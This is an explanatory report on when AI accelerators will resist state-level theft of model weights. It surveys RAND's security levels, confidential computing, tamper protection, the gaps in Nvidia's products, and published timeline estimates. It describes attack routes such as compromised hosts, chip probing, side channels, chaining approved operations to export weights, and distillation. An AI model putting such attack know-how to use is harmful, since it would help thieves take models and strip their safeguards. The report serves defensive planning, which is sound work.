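# When AI Accelerators Able to Resist State Attackers Will Be Available

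## The security levels and why the chip matters

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. AI companies use these chips in large numbers, first to train models and then to run them for users. The makers designed them mainly for speed. Security specialists now also want a chip that keeps a model secret even from a foreign intelligence service that has taken over the computer around it or can examine the chip itself in a lab. The accelerators on the market in 2026 do not meet that standard.

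### What a thief would be after

The secret is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in very large matrices, which take up terabytes for a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research institute RAND that supplied most of the field's vocabulary, concentrates on weights because they combine the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids paying for training, data collection and research, and needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of its layers), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

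A developer also can't supervise or recall a stolen model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the non-profit SL5 Task Force, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training and use the model for anything. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently.

### Where encryption runs out

A laboratory can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit across a network, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. To produce each token, the accelerator multiplies numbers derived from the user's prompt by the weights, layer after layer, and the result is correct only if the circuits hold the real numbers. (Cryptographers have schemes for calculating directly on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for a frontier model.) Because the accelerator needs the weights again for every token, a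 readable copy stays in its memory for as long as the model is in service, which may be months.

Two kinds of attacker can get at that copy. The first works through software. An accelerator sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, called the host. The host's operating system loads programs onto the accelerator, copies data into its memory and collects the results. In a conventional set-up, the host can also read the accelerator's memory. Attackers who control the host can therefore wait for the machine to decrypt the weights and then copy them, without having to break any encryption.

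The other kind of attacker has physical access to the equipment. A large model needs many accelerators working together, and the attacker can tap the wiring between them. They can also measure a chip's power draw or radio emissions while it computes and try to infer the data it is processing, which is called a side-channel attack. Or they can take a chip away and open it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators that protect a model even when the host is compromised, the links between chips are intercepted, or the hardware itself is under physical attack.

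### RAND's attackers and levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop. The table condenses both sets of definitions, as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Class it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
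|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
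| SL4 | OC4, standard state operations | 100 people of mixed professions, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations the most capable states rank highest |

In the last step, from OC4 to OC5, the attacker's staff grows tenfold and its budget a hundredfold, to a billion dollars. Even that understates the threat, because the budget covers only one operation, and an OC5 attacker starts with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND notes more generally that a state with a stock of hacking tools pays far less to use one of them than an outsider would pay to develop it. But a leading cyber power can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year, compared with more than a hundred at OC4, so a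 laboratory has to worry about OC5 only if its model is among the things a government wants most.

RAND also words SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but that one could only plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most of them. That caution reflects disagreement among the 32 experts RAND interviewed. RAND listed 38 methods of attack and had the experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about side-channel attacks. SL5 is therefore a judgement about an opponent whose methods are mostly secret, and laboratory tests cannot establish with certainty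 that a system meets it.

The levels are cumulative, and the chip becomes central at SL4. From that level up, RAND does not rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware where security matters most, and wants the critical protections built into the hardware itself. RAND reasons that states have zero-days, software flaws nobody else knows about, so any protection that depends on the host's software being sound will eventually fail. SL5 adds, among other things, a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware, and stronger measures against side channels. RAND also recommended developing an equivalent for AI models of the hardware security module, a hardened device in which banks keep their cryptographic keys.

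A secure chip wouldn't get a laboratory to SL5 by itself. An attacker could instead steal a less protected copy of the weights from elsewhere, or bribe an employee who can order a transfer. RAND says explicitly that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. But the chip still matters, because the weights have to be readable on the accelerator to be used.

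### One file on its way into the chip

The main technique for guarding data in use is confidential computing, which processes the data inside hardware that isolates it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. RAND included confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 they considered it too immature for production.

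It is easiest to follow with a single weight file. Designs vary, but in outline the file's trip goes like this:

1. The file lies in storage, encrypted. The key that opens it is somewhere else, on a key server under the laboratory's control.
2. An accelerator starts up. During manufacture its maker gave it a secret identity key, held in a small protected circuit known as the root of trust. That circuit computes a digital fingerprint of the code loaded on the chip and signs the fingerprint with the identity key, together with a fresh random number from the key server, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The signed message is an **attestation**: cryptographic proof of what the device is and which code it is running.
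3. The key server checks the signature against the maker's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved code. If both match, it sends the file's key, wrapped in a further layer of encryption that only this chip can remove.
4. The weight file passes through the host, still encrypted. An intruder there can copy it or delete it, but can't read it.
5. The accelerator decrypts the file into its own memory, and its circuits block any attempt by the host to read that memory. Whatever leaves the chip afterwards leaves encrypted.

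Thiergart and colleagues want this kind of path for SL5, with the data readable only inside the accelerator. They also describe two gaps in it as of March 2026. First, current products don't fully separate the accelerator from the host. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a TEE in the host's processor, so a flaw in one chip weakens the other. Second, attestation shows which code is running, but not whether it is harmless. An attacker might combine several individually approved operations to extract the weights, and existing accelerators have no mechanism to prevent that.

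All five steps also depend on nobody being able to get inside the chip. If a technician paid by a foreign service takes an accelerator from its rack to a laboratory, the outcome depends on how the device stands up to being opened. Engineers distinguish three relevant properties.

**Tamper evidence** means that opening the device leaves a mark, such as a broken seal or a damaged coating. This helps a good deal against someone who alters a new chip in shipping, since an inspector can reject the chip before any weights are loaded onto it. It helps much less once the weights are loaded, because discovering a theft doesn't undo it.

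**Tamper resistance** means the device is hard to open. Attackers lose time and ruin samples getting through tough casings and the shielding layers over the circuits. That may be enough against a criminal group, but an OC5 operation has years and can buy accelerators of the same model to practise on first.

**Tamper response** means the device detects tampering and erases its secrets. To protect the weight file, it would have to erase both the decrypted copy and the keys before the attacker could reach them, even with the power cut. Tamper response is the most useful of the three in this scenario and probably the most inconvenient, since a false alarm takes an expensive chip out of service.

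The identity key needs at least as much protection as the weights. An attacker who extracts it can use any computer to imitate the chip in step 2. The key server would then receive a valid signature and send the attacker the file's key. Unless the laboratory notices and removes that chip from its list, one accelerator opened in secret could expose weights that were never on it.

Chip makers haven't promised that their products will withstand any of this. As Thiergart and colleagues note, the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. A customer who turns on confidential computing today gets some useful protection against an intruder in the host's software, but no assurance against a technician with physical access to the hardware.

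### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, give substantially the same rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. That is closer to the view of Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security and who told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

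The rating warrants caution. Reuters could not verify the story, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to any attempt to distinguish a 3 from a high 2, but it matters less for the larger claim that neither company could keep out a capable state, which Anthropic has more or less conceded. In its August 2026 risk report, cited by Faisal, Anthropic treated state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise judged frontier companies' security broadly equivalent to SL3.

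Laboratories have probably made some progress. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate. Two estimates this rough are not enough to project when laboratories will reach SL5. A company can do much of the work up to SL3 itself, by restricting access, monitoring its networks and storing weights in fewer places. But it has to get accelerators with tamper response from a chip maker. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that customers must press for them before the chip's architecture is settled.

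In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Designs have since appeared for the facilities that would house the chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, which would use one-way data links and formally verified components but would have limited connectivity and fixed software. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard is written mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A model that capable would be an obvious target for one of the few billion-dollar operations a state can mount. The open questions are when accelerators fit for SL5 will exist, and whether enough of them will be in service before such a model does.

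## Deciding what counts as available

A forecast that secure accelerators will be available in 2030 can't be checked until someone defines "secure" and "available". "Available" could mean that the design is finished, that the first chip has been sold, or that a data centre is full of the new chips, and these events may be years apart.

The draft SL5 standard is the closest thing to a public list of requirements. Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to write its accelerator features into their purchase contracts as functional requirements. The detailed controls are mostly stricter than the overview, but the control on tampering leaves much unspecified.

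### What the draft standard asks of the chip

The first requirement is a built-in root of trust, which stops impostor chips and altered firmware. The draft calls for storing the root of trust's keys in a dedicated secure element that the host can't read. Accelerators that work together must also verify each other's identity directly. If they relied on the host for this, an intruder on the host could introduce an impostor chip, and the other chips would send it data.

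The accelerator must also control its own memory isolation. The draft calls for it to block direct memory access, the hardware path by which the host reaches the accelerator's memory, wherever sensitive data is stored, even against someone with full administrative rights on the host. Isolating memory, as many products do, is not enough if the host's processor controls the isolation, because an attacker who compromises that processor can then get into the accelerator too.

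Encrypted links between chips defeat wiretaps, but they don't protect data as it passes through memory that the host can reach. The draft therefore also prescribes an order of operations. The accelerator must shut the host out before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting its results before it lets the host back in. A chip that got this order wrong would expose unencrypted data on every transfer.

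Tamper protection is meant to stop an attacker from physically probing a chip. Thiergart and colleagues want it to cover the circuit that guards the keys and every other place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and memory. They also want it to begin in design and manufacturing, since an attacker who alters the chip at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses all other protections. But they leave the choice of mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment, and say only that a response "may include" erasing sensitive data. On a lenient reading, a chip that detected an intrusion and raised an alarm would comply, even if the intruder still stole the weights. On a strict reading, the chip must erase its secrets before the intruder can extract them. Forecasts about weight theft should use the strict reading, since the two could easily produce different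 dates.

The last requirement is that the chip run only authorised code. It must reject firmware without the maker's signature, whatever commands the host sends, and must also check the signatures of the individual programs that process the weights. Signatures alone don't stop a hostile host from combining approved programs to steal the model. For example, the host could run a program that copies a block of memory, then another that prepares numbers for output. Each is harmless on its own, but together they could export the model piece by piece.

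Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips that also removes the need to trust the host's processor. Or the laboratory could merge many small operations into larger "fused" programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The second remedy doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the laboratory's software more complicated. It is not yet known whether either works for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals as well as for ordinary use.

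### How close the shipping products come

Nvidia's products are the best documented. Its Blackwell generation already has a root of trust on the chip and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The physical protection is also slightly better than the draft standard suggests. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) counts "basic physical attacks" as in scope. The main example is an interposer, a device that an attacker inserts into a connection to record the traffic, which encryption makes unreadable.

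The white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but doesn't say exactly which attacks those are. ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a weak source because it is one person's technical notes, includes opening the chip package and probing the memory inside it among them. That is plausible, since the weights are readable in that memory. An attacker who could only tap a connector would probably fail, but one with a well-equipped laboratory might succeed.

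Blackwell's larger weakness against software attack is still its dependence on the host's processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this processor must be an Intel or AMD model with its own confidential-computing feature.

Rubin, the next generation, is now on the market. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on 1 October that the cloud company CoreWeave was offering it. The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack, which is a substantial improvement. The 2025 white paper described encrypted links among at most eight Blackwell GPUs, and in the generation before that, Hopper, traffic between GPUs was unencrypted. Nvidia removed encryption from those links "to improve performance", according to its developer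 documentation.

Rubin still appears to depend on the host's processor. At a briefing covered in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*, an Nvidia representative said the Vera processor's confidential-computing feature makes a rack-wide trusted environment possible. *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia's current product page, likewise describes the GPUs, the processors and their connections as one security domain. An attacker who compromises a Vera processor would therefore already be inside the protected area, whereas the draft standard calls for the accelerator to stay safe even if the host's processor is compromised. Nvidia's choice makes commercial sense because customers can move existing programs across without rewriting them and keep up to 98% of normal speed.

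In October 2026 Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, a service aimed at frontier developers. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets them run models on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre while managing the software themselves. The data centre's owner stays outside the trusted boundary, which should help against a bribed cloud administrator. The service does little against an intruder in the developer's own software, and nothing against an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip.

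The table sets the two generations against the five requirements.

| Requirement | What it stops | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Impostor chips, altered firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation controlled by the device | A compromised host reading memory | Partly: relies on the host's processor | Apparently still partly: Vera processors share the trusted domain |
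| Encrypted links | Wiretaps between chips | Yes, for up to eight GPUs | Yes, across the rack |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Probing an opened chip | No: outside the threat model | None advertised |
| Authorised code only | Malicious programs, harmful combinations | Signed firmware, but no guard against combinations | Attestation, but no guard against combinations advertised |

Even the favourable entries rely largely on Nvidia's own claims. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper on the security of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct its architecture before they could test it.

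Nvidia's rivals don't seem to be ahead. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in spring 2026, according to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. AMD's MI300 supports it in combination with SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's host processors, so it depends on the host processor much as Nvidia's chips do. Amazon's Trainium also has some confidential computing capability. None of these makers is known to sell an accelerator that erases its memory when someone opens it.

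A laboratory might be able to close one of the remaining gaps with software that guards against harmful combinations. But Thiergart and colleagues say that tamper protection and control over isolation have to be in the silicon before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A forecaster who expects the next software release to close the remaining gaps is probably thinking of a lower standard than SL5.

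### A sealed module instead of a hardened accelerator

The device discussed so far is a hardened general accelerator, a normal AI chip that can train models and run many kinds of program, with protections added. Some forecasts concern a more radical design. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular, proposes a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Outsiders could send in a prompt and receive an answer, but the hardware would allow them almost nothing else.

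The module is appealing because it would give attackers much less to target. It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its critical security properties hold, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

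The weight module is nonetheless the harder product to build, because it has to put something close to a full GPU inside the sealed enclosure. The obvious precedent, the hardware security module that banks use for their keys, contains a fairly simple cryptographic chip. Gekker and colleagues call enclosing the larger chip "substantially harder", and they want to keep the performance loss below about 10%.

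A maker of hardened accelerators can start from a chip it already sells, but the module needs a new chip that can only run trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The proposed layout stores the weights in write-once memory and keeps prompts, intermediate results and answers in a separate area. Fixed pathways connect the two, so there is no instruction that copies weights into the output. A separate monitor on the chip continuously checks that only valid operations are running.

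The opening for answers is also a weakness, because an attacker who collects enough of a language model's answers can train an imitation of it, a technique known as distillation. The bank's device doesn't have this problem because it signs a message without revealing its key, and decades of cryptographic research show why that is safe. The AI module could return only the most likely next tokens, hide the model's reasoning, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the service worse, and Gekker and colleagues note that no body of theory yet shows how much protection they give. Designers may even have to change the models themselves.

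The module would also cover less of a laboratory's work. It can't train or fine-tune a model, and researchers couldn't use it to study a model's internals, so a laboratory would still need hardened accelerators for those jobs. The module is therefore best suited to the narrow job of serving a finished, very valuable model through a restricted interface. Gekker and colleagues think the complete device is probably several years from being ready for production. Knowing when hardened accelerators will arrive is little help in predicting when the module will, and vice versa.

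### Five milestones

Once the device is settled, at least five events could count as its arrival.

1. **Agreed specification.** Chip makers and their main customers settle on a document precise enough to design from. It names the physical attacks the chip must withstand and how quickly it must erase its secrets. The March 2026 draft doesn't go that far. Gekker and colleagues still list a tamper specification for OC5 attackers as work to be done, because FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written with state attackers explicitly in scope.

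2. **Working prototype.** One device runs a large model with all the required protections switched on together. Ascend-CC would not qualify. It demonstrates isolation and sequence checking, but neither of those stops a probe.

3. **First shipment.** A customer receives production chips and can use the protections. Announcements come much earlier. Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin rack at the CES trade show in January 2026 and had it in full production by June, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, but CoreWeave's customers got access around October. Security features can lag behind the silicon too. Nvidia extended its confidential-computing support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack only in October 2026, 14 months after its white paper on Blackwell's security.

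4. **First frontier model protected.** A laboratory keeps every readable copy of one frontier model on such chips. The word "every" makes this demanding, since, as elsiejang1 observes, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that runs them. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI has arranged to add AMD and Broadcom hardware to its Nvidia fleet. Unless all the suppliers deliver, the laboratory has to confine its most valuable model to one kind of chip.

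5. **Most of the fleet protected.** More than half of the computing power that handles frontier weights sits in protected chips. Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips, because a new accelerator does far more work than an old one. The total also has to be stated. Half of one laboratory's machines is a much smaller order than half of all the AI accelerators in the world.

The order of these milestones isn't fixed. A laboratory with early access could protect a model before the chips go on general sale, and a chipmaker could ship a secure product before anyone agrees on a specification.

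The forecast date can shift by years depending on which milestone counts as "available". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues for chips that would meter their own computation so that governments could verify limits on AI training. They estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the chips, and that sufficiently widespread deployment would take another 4 years. Suppose two forecasters apply these figures to secure accelerators, and both assume that development starts in January 2027 and takes three years. They agree about the engineering, but the one who counts finished chips as available will say 2030, while the one who waits for wide deployment will say 2034.

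The confusion can even lead the forecaster who is more optimistic about development to name the later date. If the first forecaster expects development to take the full four years, finished chips arrive in January 2031. If the second expects it to take 18 months, wide deployment comes in mid-2032. The four years between the milestones are longer than the two and a half years of uncertainty about development.

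A second mismatch is that the borrowed figures are for chips with a different purpose. Ansari argues that chips for verifying treaties need only be tamper-evident, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That is reasonable for a treaty, because inspectors only need to detect a violation. But a laboratory needs to keep its weights secret, and by the time it finds a broken seal, they may already have been stolen. An estimate of when treaty chips will be available could therefore be right and still be too early for chips that protect secrets.

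The fourth milestone matters most to whether a particular model can be stolen, and a laboratory could reach it with a small share of its machines. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is different because it concerns the option of SL5, which a laboratory should be able to activate within six months of deciding to. Enough suitable chips must be obtainable by then, but no frontier model needs to be running on them already.

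## What the published estimates say and rest on

Six published figures bear on when AI accelerators able to resist state attackers will be available. They range from one year to about eight, mostly because the figures are estimates of different things. Little of the spread comes from disagreement about engineering.

Some published estimates are goals, or dates by which somebody wants the chip to exist. Others are conditional estimates of how long the work would take if a capable company started it and paid for it. A forecast in the strict sense is a probability that the chip will exist by a certain date, so it has to allow for the chance that nobody starts. A goal of 2029, a conditional estimate of three years and a forecast of 30% by 2030 can all be reasonable at the same time.

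Adding a conditional estimate to its year of publication, as readers tend to do, gives a valid date only if work began when the estimate was published. For someone asking in December 2026, it makes more sense to count from January 2027, and even that assumes a chip maker is about to begin.

### Eighteen months or eight years

The oldest figure is in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released in January 2024 (CNAS, 2024). *Secure, Governable Chips* is mainly about how governments could use features built into AI chips, above all to enforce export controls, rather than about stolen model weights. The design it outlines puts a hardened security module on every high-end chip. The module checks for approved firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence, so a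 smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that most of the necessary parts already existed in products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and that the main difficulty was protecting them against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms "as little as 18 months of involved technical effort", or as long as four years.

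That estimate assumes that the companies that design the chips do the work, or at least fully help with it, and take it seriously. CNAS didn't expect them to do this unprompted, so it proposed that the US Commerce Department promise chip makers access to export markets in return for building the features, and that the White House set up a working group to advance the effort. The four years also cover only the technical effort needed to produce a working technology, and products that use it would reach customers later.

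The range runs from July 2025 to January 2028 if counted from publication. July 2025 passed without such a chip, but that doesn't show that 18 months was too short, because the effort CNAS had in mind never visibly began. If it starts in January 2027, the range becomes July 2028 to January 2031.

A single range also hides large differences between attackers. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Roughly, a covert adversary cheats only if it can avoid being caught, while an open one doesn't care whether it is caught. CNAS tabulated the protections each setting needs, with development times for a minimal and an ideal solution. The newsletter article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* bases its timelines on that table and matches the settings to three grades of product. Firmware updates to existing chips would take months and give weak protection. Tamper-evident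 hardware would be enough where inspectors can visit. Tamper-proof hardware would have to resist state-level attackers without inspections, and the article gives it a development time of 4 to 8 years, a figure taken from CNAS.

CNAS appears to give two ranges for tamper-proofing, 18 months to 4 years and 4 to 8 years. The most likely explanation is that the first is how long a chip maker would need to reach something usable, and the second is how long it would need to reach the ideal.

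For weight theft, the longer range of four to eight years looks like the right one. A spy who has taken an accelerator to a laboratory is an open adversary in CNAS's sense, since he doesn't need to hide the broken seal once he has the weights. The 18-month estimate is probably for an easier job. Four to eight years from January 2024 is January 2028 to January 2032, and from January 2027 it is January 2031 to January 2035.

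These figures are CNAS's own judgement, not commitments from Nvidia or AMD, and as the newsletter notes, they come without cost estimates.

### Five years for the whole of SL5

The estimate of about five years associated with RAND's May 2024 report is for SL5 as a whole. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues described it as a "five-plus-year timeline for achieving SL-5 security". They use it to argue that partnerships between government and AI companies need funding and institutions that can survive a change of administration. They don't split the five years into parts or say when they began.

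Besides the chip, SL5 requires isolated networks, vetted staff, guarded buildings and much else, so its date depends on the slowest part. If the buildings take five years, SL5 takes at least five even if the accelerator is ready in four, while an accelerator that takes seven would make a five-year estimate for SL5 too short. The figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for the chip. At most it suggests that people close to the subject expected the slowest part to take at least five years, and the "plus" sets no upper limit.

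RAND's method also gives only limited support for an estimate of how long development would take. Its experts scored how feasible attacks were, and no step yields a development time. A figure in years would have to rest on the general judgement of the authors and the people they interviewed.

Of those 32 people, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists, so between them they knew how slowly such organisations change. The rest were six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND lists no group of chip designers, though some individuals may have had that background. The five-year estimate therefore deserves some weight for how long it takes to reorganise a company's security, but less for how long it takes to build an unfamiliar kind of chip.

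RAND also gives a reason to expect delay. It warns that it probably underestimates the strongest attackers, because state agencies use methods that outsiders don't know about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A chip maker designing against published attacks could therefore finish on schedule with a chip that can't resist the strongest state attackers.

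Five years from May 2024 is May 2029. If the "five-plus" years run from the 2026 agenda instead, the date is July 2031 or later. The estimate didn't shrink in the two years between the reports, perhaps because hardly any of the work had begun, or perhaps because Gekker and colleagues carried an old figure forward.

### A cheap enclosure that shows tampering

The most detailed set of numbers appeared in April 2025 in *Part II* of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). *Part II* describes how to build "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. For example, an AI developer could use them to prove to a regulator or a rival country that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing how the model works. One component, the guarantee processor, monitors what the accelerator does. A secure enclosure keeps the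 owner from interfering with the hardware inside.

Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that "could be deployed within 1-3 years" and estimate that it would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, which a team of five could finish in two years at most. The tasks they list for the whole system, of which the enclosure is a small part, add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they expect the full effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million.

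The approach is cheap because it only has to be tamper-evident and it adapts existing tools, such as seals, locks and the cameras that data centres already have. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they don't think this ruins the idea, since a cheat would have to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

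That argument works for a treaty, because a violator needs thousands of accelerators. Someone stealing model weights may need only one, and a large fleet gives them more devices to choose from.

Petrie and Aarne give no time estimate for a sealed enclosure that erases its contents. They rank tamper resistance below tamper evidence because they expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect model weights. They would make any promising way to resist an openly hostile state a separate project, and they suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether such a method is feasible.

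Petrie and Aarne looked at the products on sale. Four devices, all from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers could probably get into today's best enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. None of these products was designed for an AI chip that gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat. The estimate of "1 to 3 years" is for a different device, not for an accelerator that can resist state attackers.

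Two longer ranges in the same report are more relevant to when accelerators able to resist state attackers will be available. The first is for the complete flexHEG system, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be deployed within 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to fit to existing machines. If it doesn't, deployment will have to wait until accelerator designers build it in.

The second range covers that case, and its derivation is simple. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs, which they call a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, and their best information was that major changes to an architecture take about three years. They then add the time until older chips no longer matter for frontier work, which they put at 2.7 to 3.9 years from data on Nvidia's sales by the research group Epoch AI:

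- shortest case: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
- longest case: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The estimated time runs from when the manufacturer actively begins work. Had that happened in April 2025, the built-in version would displace older accelerators between late 2028 and early 2033. If work begins in January 2027, the range becomes autumn 2030 to late 2034. The total is no more reliable than its first term, which rests on hearsay about one company. It also assumes that the changes are no harder than other major ones, though tamper response that can resist state attackers might well be harder.

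Petrie and Aarne also set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and the AI of the 2030s may still run in them. Their own range for a retrofit, counted from publication, starts in April 2027, so the goal was reachable only if nearly everything went right.

According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two philanthropic funders in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. The funding was less than half the lower end of the budget Petrie and Aarne proposed five months later. The prototype they mention in their report measured an accelerator's power use, so it was part of the monitoring system and didn't show how to build an enclosure.

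By about the start of 2026, the newsletter's author could find no active flexHEG projects and judged that progress had stalled. Two start-ups were working on related hardware: Tamper Sec was developing physical defences that customers can add to existing servers, and Earendil was developing a device that irreversibly destroys hardware when someone tampers with it. The author found little public information on how secure either product is. A product announcement from either company would be little evidence that its product can resist a state until capable attackers have tested it.

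### Dates chosen because of the danger

Later in 2025, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for the Institute for Progress. The essay proposed a national programme to reach SL5, with the White House coordinating the work across government over two to three years. The aim was to make SL5 an option that laboratories or agencies could switch to quickly if a model turned out to need it.

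For hardware, Nevo first wants government agencies to license or release techniques against tampering and signal leaks that they have partly kept to themselves, so that chip makers can use them in ordinary designs. A government body would run test beds where specialists try to break into AI hardware. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also fund new components that withstand advanced physical and side-channel attacks.

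Nevo's target for this research is at least Technology Readiness Level 5, and preferably higher. On this nine-level scale, level 5 means engineers have shown that a component works in realistic conditions, and level 9 means the finished system has worked in actual use. A sprint that met its minimum target on time would therefore deliver tested components in 2027 or 2028. Someone would still have to design them into an accelerator and manufacture it.

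The "tens of billions in funding" in Nevo's proposal is for building full-scale secure data centres, which the government would own. He gives no separate price or schedule for the hardware research.

Nevo wants a government programme because he doesn't trust the market to provide the security needed. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind. Petrie and Aarne put tamper resistance low on their list because they think commercial demand would probably produce it. These views conflict, so a forecaster has to choose between them.

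So far the evidence favours Nevo. Customers have paid for encryption and isolation, but no large chip maker has yet produced an accelerator with tamper response. The newsletter's author similarly argues that chip makers would probably have invested more in tamper-proofing already if the commercial incentives had been strong. Those incentives could still grow as models become more capable and their theft does more damage.

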